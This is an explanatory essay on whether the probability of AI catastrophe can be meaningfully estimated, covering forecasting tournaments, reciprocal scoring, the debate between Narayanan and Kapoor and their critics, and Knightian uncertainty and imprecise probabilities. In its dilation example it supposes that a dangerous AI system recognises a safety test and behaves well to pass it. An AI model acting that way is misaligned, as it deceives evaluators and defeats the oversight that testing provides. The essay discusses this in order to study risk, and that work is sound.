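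Larger overestimates are easier to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to events that are really one in a million, 300 independent questions are enough to detect the error, because a true probability of 1% would leave only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

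A weaker version of the argument still applies to every existing record. The 2022 tournament has 38 answered questions and the Good Judgment study had 380, most of them not about very rare events. The number of questions required also grows as the probabilities shrink. Showing that 0.1% is far too high takes about 3,000 questions with no event, and showing it for 0.001% takes about 300,000. The questions also have to be independent. A thousand questions about whether different share prices will halve next month are closer to one question, because a single crash could decide most of them. A forecaster who passed the test on share prices would have shown skill with rare events in markets, which may not carry over to other subjects, as in the example of the election expert and the aliens.

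Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the scoring rules penalize underestimates much more severely than overestimates, as the specialists' scores showed in the imagined nuclear war. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, which doesn't quite follow. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible values for a risk. Under either scoring rule, the best report is the average, 3.4%. That is 34 times the middle value, but it is also the probability the forecaster actually assigns to the event, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated it. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the rules reward the average and suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by their true belief. A reader who sees only "3.4%" can't tell that the forecaster considered 0.1% just as plausible as 10%. This is a reason to publish the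 range as well, but it doesn't show that the forecast is too high.

Tetlock and colleagues, by contrast, recommend logarithmic scores for extreme risks because these scores penalize a missed catastrophe far more than a false alarm, and society also loses far more from a missed catastrophe.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, set out the theory behind reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions. In their version, an organiser randomly divides forecasters with good records into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organiser can then score forecasts within days, even on a question about an engineered pandemic in the next 25 years.

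In theory, a forecaster who knows only that the other team's members are capable and trying hard should expect them to arrive somewhere near the truth. The best way to predict their answer is then to work out the right answer. Karger and colleagues describe this as a game-theory equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own forecast. Honest effort by everyone is one equilibrium, but there are others. If both teams expect each other to write 1% for every risk without thinking, anyone who does careful research and writes something else will lose points. The organisers therefore need rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, which is one reason for keeping the teams apart.

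Reciprocal scoring has worked in at least one setting where researchers could check it. Forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies were as good under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring. Participants in such a study can look for new evidence, and two teams that both find it will move towards the same answer because of that evidence. There is less new evidence to find about AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament also published its medians, so a team that has to guess another team's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI can now start from 0.38% for superforecasters or 3% for experts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later estimates to cluster around these figures, which would look like growing agreement even if nobody had learned anything.

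The method also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If both teams say 5% and the truth is 0.1%, both get perfect scores, and a lone forecaster who says 0.1% does badly. Karger and colleagues call such measures a silver standard, to be trusted only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. They would use reciprocal scoring alongside sets of short-range questions about early signs of a long-run risk, because real outcomes can settle those questions. They also suggest training people in simulated worlds to judge probabilities below 1%. A simulation can produce thousands of rare events with known probabilities, so it could identify people like G fairly quickly. It would test how well they handle small numbers, but it couldn't test their judgment about whether advanced AI can be controlled, because its designers don't know the answer.

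### AI forecasters

By July 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as well as superforecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems in a running comparison were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which often concern one-off events. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

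AI forecasters could make the test for exaggerated small risks practical. Few people would agree to forecast 1,400 very unlikely events, but an AI system can do it in hours, and organisers can generate questions automatically from economic or conflict data. They could also ask the system for the same probability as a percentage and as "1 in X", in separate sessions, to see whether its answers depend on the format as much as the public's did. The hard part would be finding enough rare events that don't all depend on the same crash or war.

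An AI system that passed the test would deserve some trust on similar rare events. Its estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe would still be untested against outcomes. That estimate would also not be independent of human estimates, because AI systems learn from text that includes the published surveys and the arguments about them. Agreement between systems would add little evidence, since many learn from much the same text. Reciprocal scoring would not help either, because copies of one model could predict each other's answers almost perfectly and score very well even if those answers were badly wrong.

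## The dispute over whether AI probabilities are made up

Nobody can check estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe against outcomes, whether the estimates come from models, surveys or AI systems. Some critics conclude that the numbers are made up and that governments should ignore them. Defenders reply that any decision about AI relies on some estimate of the risk, stated or not.

### Three ways to convince a sceptic

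The best-known version of the criticism is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. In their view, none of these justifies estimates of AI catastrophe.

Insurers can use past cases to price a driver's accident risk, even though the estimate might vary by 20% or so depending on which other drivers they count. People looking for a reference class for AI catastrophe have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster is unsure about.

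Their example of a probability based on theory comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of the computing power human-level AI would need, which assume that a machine needs about as many computations as a brain. Even if that assumption is right, it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of the machine.

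That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Few participants supported their forecasts with quantitative models. Participants speculated, for example, that AI might cool the Earth to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think forecasters are better at it than anyone else. They argue that forecasters' records on other questions don't help, because the skill may not carry over and exaggerating small risks barely affects their scores.

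All of this is good evidence that the numbers have weak support, but not that they have none. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. They cite Tetlock's example of Greece leaving the euro, which had no precedent in 2015 but could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. AI catastrophe is harder to match to past events, but they offer no test for when the match is too poor to support a probability.

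### Reliability and legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state acts illegitimately when it limits people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that relies on a forecast to stop companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download owes an explanation because the people who lose by the rule can't opt out, whereas readers can ignore the odds someone publishes for a horse race.

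Even an accurate estimate could fail this standard. If the AI experts' 3% were exactly right, a minister who couldn't explain to the public where it came from would still, on this view, have no right to impose burdens because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object when companies and other private decision-makers use the same forecasts. Calling the forecasts "too unreliable to inform policy" is therefore partly a political judgement about what governments owe their citizens.

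The critics accept in principle that single events can have probabilities, which von Mises denied. They say they object to the evidence behind the AI estimates. Better evidence could remove that objection, though they don't expect any.

Critics of these probabilities worry most about their use in cost-benefit analysis. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. At 0.01%, the expected loss is still 800,000 lives. Because the potential loss is so large, almost any probability, however poorly supported, can justify a great sacrifice.

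### Alexander's defence

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the argument in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. He begins by pointing out that words are vague. Reaching Pluto and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but the first would take extraordinary luck and the second would take new physics. Similarly, "unlikely" covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of a Mars landing, though a space agency might plan differently for each.

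People can misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for that label, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. Still, Khan's number made it clear how far her idea of optimism was from theirs. Alexander also cites studies in which even the last digit of a superforecaster's estimate is informative, so an estimate of 23% is better than one rounded to 20%. But Friedman and colleagues found no detectable gain in accuracy when the average superforecaster used steps finer than about nine percentage points. The argument from clarity supports saying 5% instead of "unlikely", but it offers little support for distinguishing 5% from 6%.

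Alexander denies that a probability has to convey how much its author knows. He would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unnamed process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. A plain "no" doesn't convey this either. He answers "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and gives the same answer about drinking monkey blood, which no studies have examined, but people can ask him separately how good his evidence is.

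In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode about Alexander's essay, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani call it insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and complete ignorance. That is too harsh, since a single bet on the next coin toss is worth the same in each case. But the difference matters to governments, because they can wait and learn more before deciding. Suppose there are two estimates of 10%. One rests on a long record and will barely move, while the other has a one-in-five chance of rising to 40% after a year of research and a four-in-five chance of falling to 2.5%. Only the second gives a reason to pay for the research before deciding. Alexander's advice to ask about an estimate works in conversation, but a politician who reads "10%" in a headline usually has nobody to ask.

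Alexander's argument is stronger for forecasters with a track record. Suppose Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. The group's forecasts are well calibrated, and prediction markets and other good forecasters independently reach similar estimates. The number changes with the news by amounts most people find sensible, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of impeachment, and offers to call it a "shmrobability" if anyone objects.

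He then gives shmrobabilities of 66% for a Mars landing before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and asks readers to treat them the same way. The 20% has few of the properties he just listed. Nobody can check its calibration, good forecasters don't converge on it, and no trader can profit in the long run from bets on a single extinction. It could still change with the news, although most participants in the 2022 tournament hardly changed their estimates. A year earlier Alexander had given 33% with no deadline, and he didn't show in either essay how he got from his arguments to his number.

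Another complaint is that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has estimated a 20% chance of a global AI catastrophe. Alexander compares quoting this to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. He is right that both statements refer to people who have arguments but aren't arguments themselves. But climatologists largely agree about global warming, while leading AI researchers disagree about catastrophe, so one researcher's 20% should change a listener's view much less.

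### Fifty per cent for total ignorance

Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics or space travel. However, he says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He argues that anyone who finds this absurd must know something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. He made the same point in 2023 with a nonsense question, saying he would give a 50% probability that "bloxors" are "greeblic".

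This is the principle of indifference again, and it contradicts itself when applied to a second question. Suppose a person gives 50% to "bloxors are greeblic". They know just as little about "bloxors are greeblic and plonky" and "bloxors are greeblic but not plonky". If each of these also gets 50%, the two add up to 100%, so bloxors are certainly greeblic, which contradicts the first answer. The person could instead give them 25% each, treating "greeblic" as the basic idea and the others as halves of it. But another language might have a single word for "greeblic and plonky". Its speakers would start by giving 50% to the claim that bloxors have that property, and would then have to give "bloxors are greeblic" more than 50%. Grossi likewise changed the probability that AI causes destruction just by dividing up the ways to survive differently.

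If someone arbitrarily labels the outcomes of Alexander's unnamed process "heads" and "tails", the labelling makes 50% the right probability for each, even if one outcome is nearly certain. The word "catastrophe" wasn't assigned arbitrarily, so this reasoning doesn't support 50% for an AI catastrophe. The rest of his argument still holds without the 50%, since people who reject that figure do rely on background knowledge. Most of that knowledge is about how other technologies turned out, so the question remains whether AI belongs with them.

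### The critical rationalist objection

Chugg and Masrani are critical rationalists, who follow Popper in thinking that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then criticise them. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani, who researches Bayesian statistics, accepts probabilities that data or simulations constrain but objects to numbers that only report someone's confidence. In *The Precipice*, Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has something like a one-in-two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. He says nobody would learn anything from this exchange, because people can defend any number this way.

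Masrani's parody is a little unfair, because he invented his figure, while Ord was summarising the views of many researchers. Other people can check whether Ord's summary is accurate, but they would only be checking what researchers believe, which is Masrani's complaint.

Masrani also denies that we can learn anything about the future from a good forecasting record. Alexander's predictions for 2019 were well calibrated. For example, 31 of the 37 he made with 80% confidence were right. Masrani argues that a few hundred pub quiz questions would have shown the same thing, that Alexander knows how far to trust himself. This goes too far, because Alexander's numbers separated more likely events from less likely ones before they happened, and someone could have used them to plan. The predictions he made at 90% or 95% came true 21 times out of 22, and those at 50% or 60% came true 22 times out of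 33.

Masrani's better objection is that people can't forecast events that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. He puts superintelligent AI in this group, along with the mass starvation that Thomas Malthus predicted. Halley's comet, by contrast, will return whatever people learn. However, scores on AI tests also depend on future discoveries, and respondents to Epoch AI's survey forecast several scores closely a year ahead. Dependence on new knowledge makes forecasting harder, especially over long periods, but not impossible.

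Masrani thinks people should make decisions by inventing options, criticising them and choosing the one that survives best. Alexander had imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day, and argued that a president who alerts the military but not the banana plantations has made a judgement of probability. Masrani answers that alerting the plantations doesn't survive criticism. Masrani's method encourages people to look for new options, and it explains why decision-makers often prefer explanations to forecasts. Chugg and Masrani quote Michael Story, who has written about superforecasting, as saying that some of the most useful material the British government adviser Dominic Cummings received during the pandemic was qualitative. The method is less useful for questions of degree. If spending $1 billion on AI safety and spending $10 billion both survive criticism,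 somebody still has to judge how much the extra $9 billion would reduce the risk.

Masrani thinks the risks of AI deserve time and money. His first choice was to do nothing, but Alexander, Yudkowsky and others successfully criticised that option. He reached a conclusion similar to Alexander's without giving a probability.

### A forecaster's reply

A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Much of the reply is about clarity, and it cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers took the same phrases to mean very different probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's word "negligible" can also be read in different ways.

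The reply also compares forecasts with commentary before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, one magazine wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't move, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and a headline two weeks before the invasion said flatly that it would not happen. The comparison is a good case for putting numbers on one-off events, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. But the forecasters could follow reports of troops massing at a border, and AI catastrophe has no equally clear warning sign.

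A more relevant argument is that people can use numbers to find out why they disagree. In the product manager's example, one person puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They then learn that an AI-enabled cyberattack has cut off America's electricity for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in 1,000. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

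The first person's numbers are in fact incoherent. Their estimate before the attack has to be at least

P(attack) × P(catastrophe given attack) = 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

which is ten times the one in a million they started with. They could have moved to 1 in 100,000 without contradiction, but not to 1 in 1,000. The slip supports the product manager's case, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "negligible" and "worrying".

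### Whether unreliability cuts both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

As an objection to "unnecessary", this seems right. Suppose a rule would cost $100 billion and would cut by a tenth the probability *p* of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The rule is worth its cost if

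*p* × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $100 billion,

which means if *p* is above 1%. Anyone who opposes the rule because it costs too much is treating *p* as lower than 1%, and that estimate needs a basis just as much as 10% does.

The objection is weaker against the claim "likely to increase the risk". A doctor can know that a drug makes strokes more likely without knowing a patient's chance of having one. Narayanan and Kapoor still need reasons for the claim. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that rivals can match the best AI systems within months, so restrictions would delay them only briefly, and that a society that had relied on restrictions would be badly prepared when they failed. These reasons mostly concern criminals and hostile states misusing AI, and they apply less clearly to AI that escapes its developers'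 control.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, one can ask how likely an impact is if nobody acts. AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A p(doom) of 10% doesn't show whether a rule would lower the risk to 9.9% or to 5%. Low estimates have this problem as well as high ones.

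Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The first reader replied that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Screening orders for synthetic DNA meets both conditions. But a very large programme to keep advanced AI under control might be a waste of money if the risk is 0.01% and far too small if it is 20%, so whoever sets its budget has to decide which estimate is closer to the truth.

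### Cowen and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

The economist Tyler Cowen went further in 2023, arguing that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. Nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. Grossi adds that people first built steam engines to pump water out of mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. In Cowen's view, extinction caused by AI is one of many equally distant possibilities. He also thinks that long arguments about the future tend towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how things fall apart than how they hold together. He concludes that we should "take the plunge".

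Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describing the fallacy as the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He tried three ways of repairing Cowen's argument and rejected them all. If Cowen is relying on the low rate at which inventions have wiped out humanity, Alexander can point to the high rate at which more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors. If Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, Alexander answers that the same reasoning would make it safe to ignore a 100-mile-long alien starship, since killing us is only one of a hundred things the aliens might want. He objects that the hundred possibilities need not be equally specific or equally likely. He is right, but his own 50% has the same flaw, because it relies on a list of only two possibilities. The third repair assumes that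 anything unproven has no chance of happening. Alexander compares this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Cowen has a better defence than these. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, nobody can foresee those of restricting it either. Restrictions might delay a cure for a disease or leave the technology to a worse government. The unforeseeable effects on each side would cancel, like the risks of dropping and not dropping a pencil, leaving only the short-run effects. Cowen thinks people can predict those, though imperfectly, and they include large benefits. If he is also right that long arguments produce gloomy conclusions whatever the truth, then a long gloomy argument is weak evidence for its conclusion.

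This defence depends on having no more reason to fear disaster from AI than from restricting it. People have described in some detail how AI might end the world, which nobody has done for dropping a pencil. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a government can lift a restriction it regrets, although the delay may have led to deaths. Cowen could reply that these descriptions are the gloomy arguments he distrusts. He would then have to say how far to discount them, and Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%.

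### Better methods instead of no numbers

Specialists in existential risk had criticised their own estimates years earlier. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They judged each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups and the usefulness of its results, and found none best overall. Some estimates differed by more than any of the AI forecasters' medians do. Two analyses of the danger from research on influenza viruses used the same simple model but reached probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Beard and colleagues also found that researchers often cite poor estimates when better ones exist, such as a figure for supervolcanoes that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

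The doomsday argument uses no evidence about any hazard. If people today are equally likely to be living at any point in humanity's history, there is a 2.5% chance that they are in its last fortieth. The time left would then be at most 1/39 of the time already past. For a species 200,000 years old, that is about 5,100 years, so on this argument humanity has a 97.5% chance of lasting longer. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low on everything except ease of use. They add that even a weak argument can help people choose a starting credence, which matters more than usual when there is little evidence to revise it.

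Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that a probability has to specify how severe the catastrophe is. He warned that better analyses would need large investments, and said researchers should design them to help people make decisions. Beard and colleagues agreed with most of this in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but saw some easy improvements in how researchers choose and apply methods.

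Nobody in this exchange thought the existing numbers were good. Baum's institute, GCRI, says in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that past events cannot supply a probability for catastrophes that have never happened. Beard and colleagues still want numbers, because governments and researchers must decide which risks to work on first and sometimes accept more of one risk to reduce another. They recommend structured surveys of experts, such as the Delphi method. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining opinions helps when the people surveyed may share a bias. Structured surveys do at least make experts give reasons that others can examine, and Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for such reasons.

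### Who has to prove what

Beard and colleagues begin their review with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions need stronger evidence than other claims because the stakes are higher. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out to be healthy as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm.

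Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The comparison is awkward because there are about 100,000 flights a day, while humanity can be wiped out only once. But the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times higher than this limit, so a stricter or looser limit would make little difference. Critics might say that his principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always claim a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this answer relies on numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

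Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on those who want to restrict AI. They list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as the attraction of AI research for people who think AI will change the world, but leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because nobody is using low estimates to justify limits on freedom. Correcting only for exaggeration is fair when deciding whether a ban is justified, but it would bias an estimate of the risk downward.

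The two burdens apply to different decisions. Price was criticising an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, not arguing for a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose bans, but not all government action. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list three features that make a measure harder to justify: it acts before any harm has occurred, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of making law. An emergency order requiring AI companies to get a licence for every new model could have all three, while a grant to improve hospitals' computer security has only the first. One could agree with Price that the risk is too serious to dismiss and with Narayanan and Kapoor that it doesn't yet justify the emergency order.

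Their recent work is more about preparation than probabilities. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as a separate species. This comparison is also a choice of reference class, and it favours a low estimate of the risk even without a number. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly. They want society to become more resilient, and they plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, as an early warning that it may soon improve itself. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and his colleagues distinguish open-ended research from tasks with checkable answers, where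 progress has been rapid. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which Yates describes, came ten days later and fits that distinction, because a computer could check it.

If everyone in the dispute accepted a 1% chance of AI catastrophe, Cowen would lose his main premise, that nobody can foresee such things. Alexander and Masrani would still disagree about what the 1% meant, but both already support work on the risk. Supporters and opponents of strict regulation would still disagree about much more. Price considers 1% far too high to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor would still ask whether the government could justify the rules to the people they would burden, and whether the rules would reduce the risk at all.

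## Knightian uncertainty and alternatives to a single probability

People who think AI catastrophe has no well-founded probability often call it a case of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Knight himself was more open to numerical probabilities than the term suggests. Economists and philosophers have since developed several ways to reason about a risk without assigning it a single probability.

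### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Nearly the same share of a champagne maker's bottles bursts every year, so the maker treats the loss as a fixed cost, like wages. Since nobody in a competitive market earns a profit just by bearing a hazard that everyone can measure, Knight argued that profit comes from hazards that can't be measured.

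Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. People can calculate an *a priori* probability from general principles, as with a perfect die. They find a statistical probability by counting cases, as with fires in buildings. The third kind is an estimate, which people make when there is "no valid basis of any kind" for grouping the case with others, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge a factory. He called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

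In Knight's account, a manufacturer considering a larger factory estimates how it will do, then how likely that estimate is to be right, and acts on both. Knight objected only to treating the resulting probability as an objective chance. He also thought the difference between counting and estimating was a matter of degree, because nothing is completely unique and people can always group similar cases if they accept a loose enough similarity. Another option was to group one person's judgements on many kinds of questions and see how often they were right, which is close to what forecasting tournaments do. By Knight's standards, a scientist's 10% probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate rather than a measurement, but someone who has nothing better may act on it.

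John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, defines probability as the degree of belief that the evidence justifies, and argues that some probabilities have no number and can't even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, a person deciding whether to take an umbrella may have no good reason to call rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or as likely as not.

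Keynes also distinguished an argument's probability from its weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind it. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* explains that, for Keynes, relevant evidence always adds weight, though it may raise or lower the probability. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that when he later wrote that people should not rely much on "very uncertain" matters, he did not mean very improbable ones. An actuary's estimate of 1% and a guess of 1% give the same probability, but the guess has much less weight.

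In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered the weather only moderately so. He saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war, the price of copper in 20 years or the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. People have to act anyway, so they assume that the present will continue, trust the opinions that market prices reflect, or copy the majority. Keynes warned that opinions formed in these ways can change suddenly and violently. Forecasters also copy the majority when they move their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI towards the published medians.

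Keynes was too pessimistic about some of these examples. Forecasters have since shown some skill on political questions, even over 25 years. But nobody has shown similar skill at predicting the consequences of a radically new invention, the example closest to AI.

### Ellsberg's urn

Knight thought that someone who knows an urn contains red and black balls, but not how many of each, would have to bet as if the two colours were equally likely. Daniel Ellsberg found that many people do not bet this way.

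In Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example, an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, and a winning bet pays $100. They choose first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Most people choose red and then "black or yellow", which are the two bets with known chances, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90.

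No set of probabilities fits both choices. If the person maximises expected winnings, preferring red to black implies

P(red) > P(black).

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and therefore P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first choice.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people deliberately make such choices, which break the rules of rational choice written by the statistician Leonard Savage. Ellsberg tried his examples on Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson followed the rules, but Savage broke them and, after thinking it over, kept to his choices.

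Ellsberg suggested that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. His rule for valuing a bet is

value = (1 − *w*) × (expected payoff at the best estimate) + *w* × (lowest expected payoff),

where *w* is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the person has less confidence in the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate is 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and *w* is one quarter.

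| Bet | Expected payoff at best estimate | Lowest expected payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $33.33 | $0 | $25.00 |
| Red or yellow | $66.67 | $33.33 | $58.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

For any *w* above zero, a bet on red ranks above a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" ranks above a bet on "red or yellow", which matches most people's choices.

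Those who consider the common choice rational say that a person may reasonably care about the quality of the evidence for a probability as well as the probability itself. Howard Raiffa, who commented on Ellsberg's paper, answered that a coin toss can remove the ambiguity. If a person tosses a fair coin to choose between betting on black and yellow, the chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the urn contains. With 50 black balls and 10 yellow ones, for example, the chance is half of 50/90 plus half of 10/90, which equals 1/3. The bet is then as good as a bet on red, so there seems to be no reason to pay extra for red.

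This is a good answer for someone who can choose which colour to bet on. It is less helpful for catastrophes, because a government can't toss a coin to decide whether it loses or gains from a disaster.

### Ranges of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities used instead of a single number. For black in Ellsberg's urn, the range is 0 to 2/3. De Finetti's betting argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a person will name one price and accept either side of the bet. Someone with a range can set separate buying and selling prices. For a ticket that pays $100 if black is drawn, they might refuse to pay anything to buy it and refuse to sell it for less than $66.67. If they accept a trade only when its expected value is at least zero under every probability in the range, no bookmaker can guarantee them a loss, because a guaranteed loss has a negative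 expected value under any coherent probability.

A range also shows readers how weak the evidence is, unlike a single figure such as 3%. But even a wide range covers only the possibilities its author has considered, so it doesn't address Grossi's uncertainty about whether the list is complete.

A person who holds a range of probabilities learns from evidence by updating each one separately. The range usually narrows, but sometimes it widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, which philosophers call dilation.

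Suppose a new AI system has exactly a 10% chance of being dangerous, and developers have a test that safe systems pass 90% of the time. Nobody knows how often dangerous systems pass, because a dangerous system might recognise the test and behave well. If *m* is the chance that a dangerous system passes, then

P(dangerous, given a pass) = 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.81),

P(dangerous, given a failure) = 0.1(1 − *m*) / (0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.09).

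Since *m* could be anything from 0 to 1, the risk is between 0% and 11% after a pass and between 0% and 53% after a failure. The developers started with a precise estimate of 10%, but either result leaves them with a range.

This can lead to strange decisions. Suppose cancelling the release is worthwhile if the risk is above 10.5%, and the developers act on the top of their range. They would release the system before the test but cancel the release after it, whether the system passed or failed. They could avoid this reversal by choosing a plan in advance, but the plan with the smallest worst-case loss is to release the system whatever the test result.

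Some defenders of imprecise probability accept dilation. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* cites the economist Jochen Runde's point that new evidence can reveal that we know less than we thought. That explains why some ranges widen, but not why this one does, because the developers knew from the start that they didn't know *m*. The problem comes from looking only at the top of the range. We get 11% by assuming that dangerous systems always pass and 53% by assuming that they never do, and those assumptions can't both be true.

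The other main objection is that ranges can leave choices undecided. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.1%, a range from 0.01% to 10% doesn't determine whether to take it. Defenders may say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter either, but a minister who postpones the decision goes without the precaution in the meantime. The ends of the range also need justifying. A sceptic who asks where a single estimate of 3% came from can ask the same about 0.01% and 10%, and people may disagree as much about ranges as they do about single estimates.

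### Belief and Plausibility

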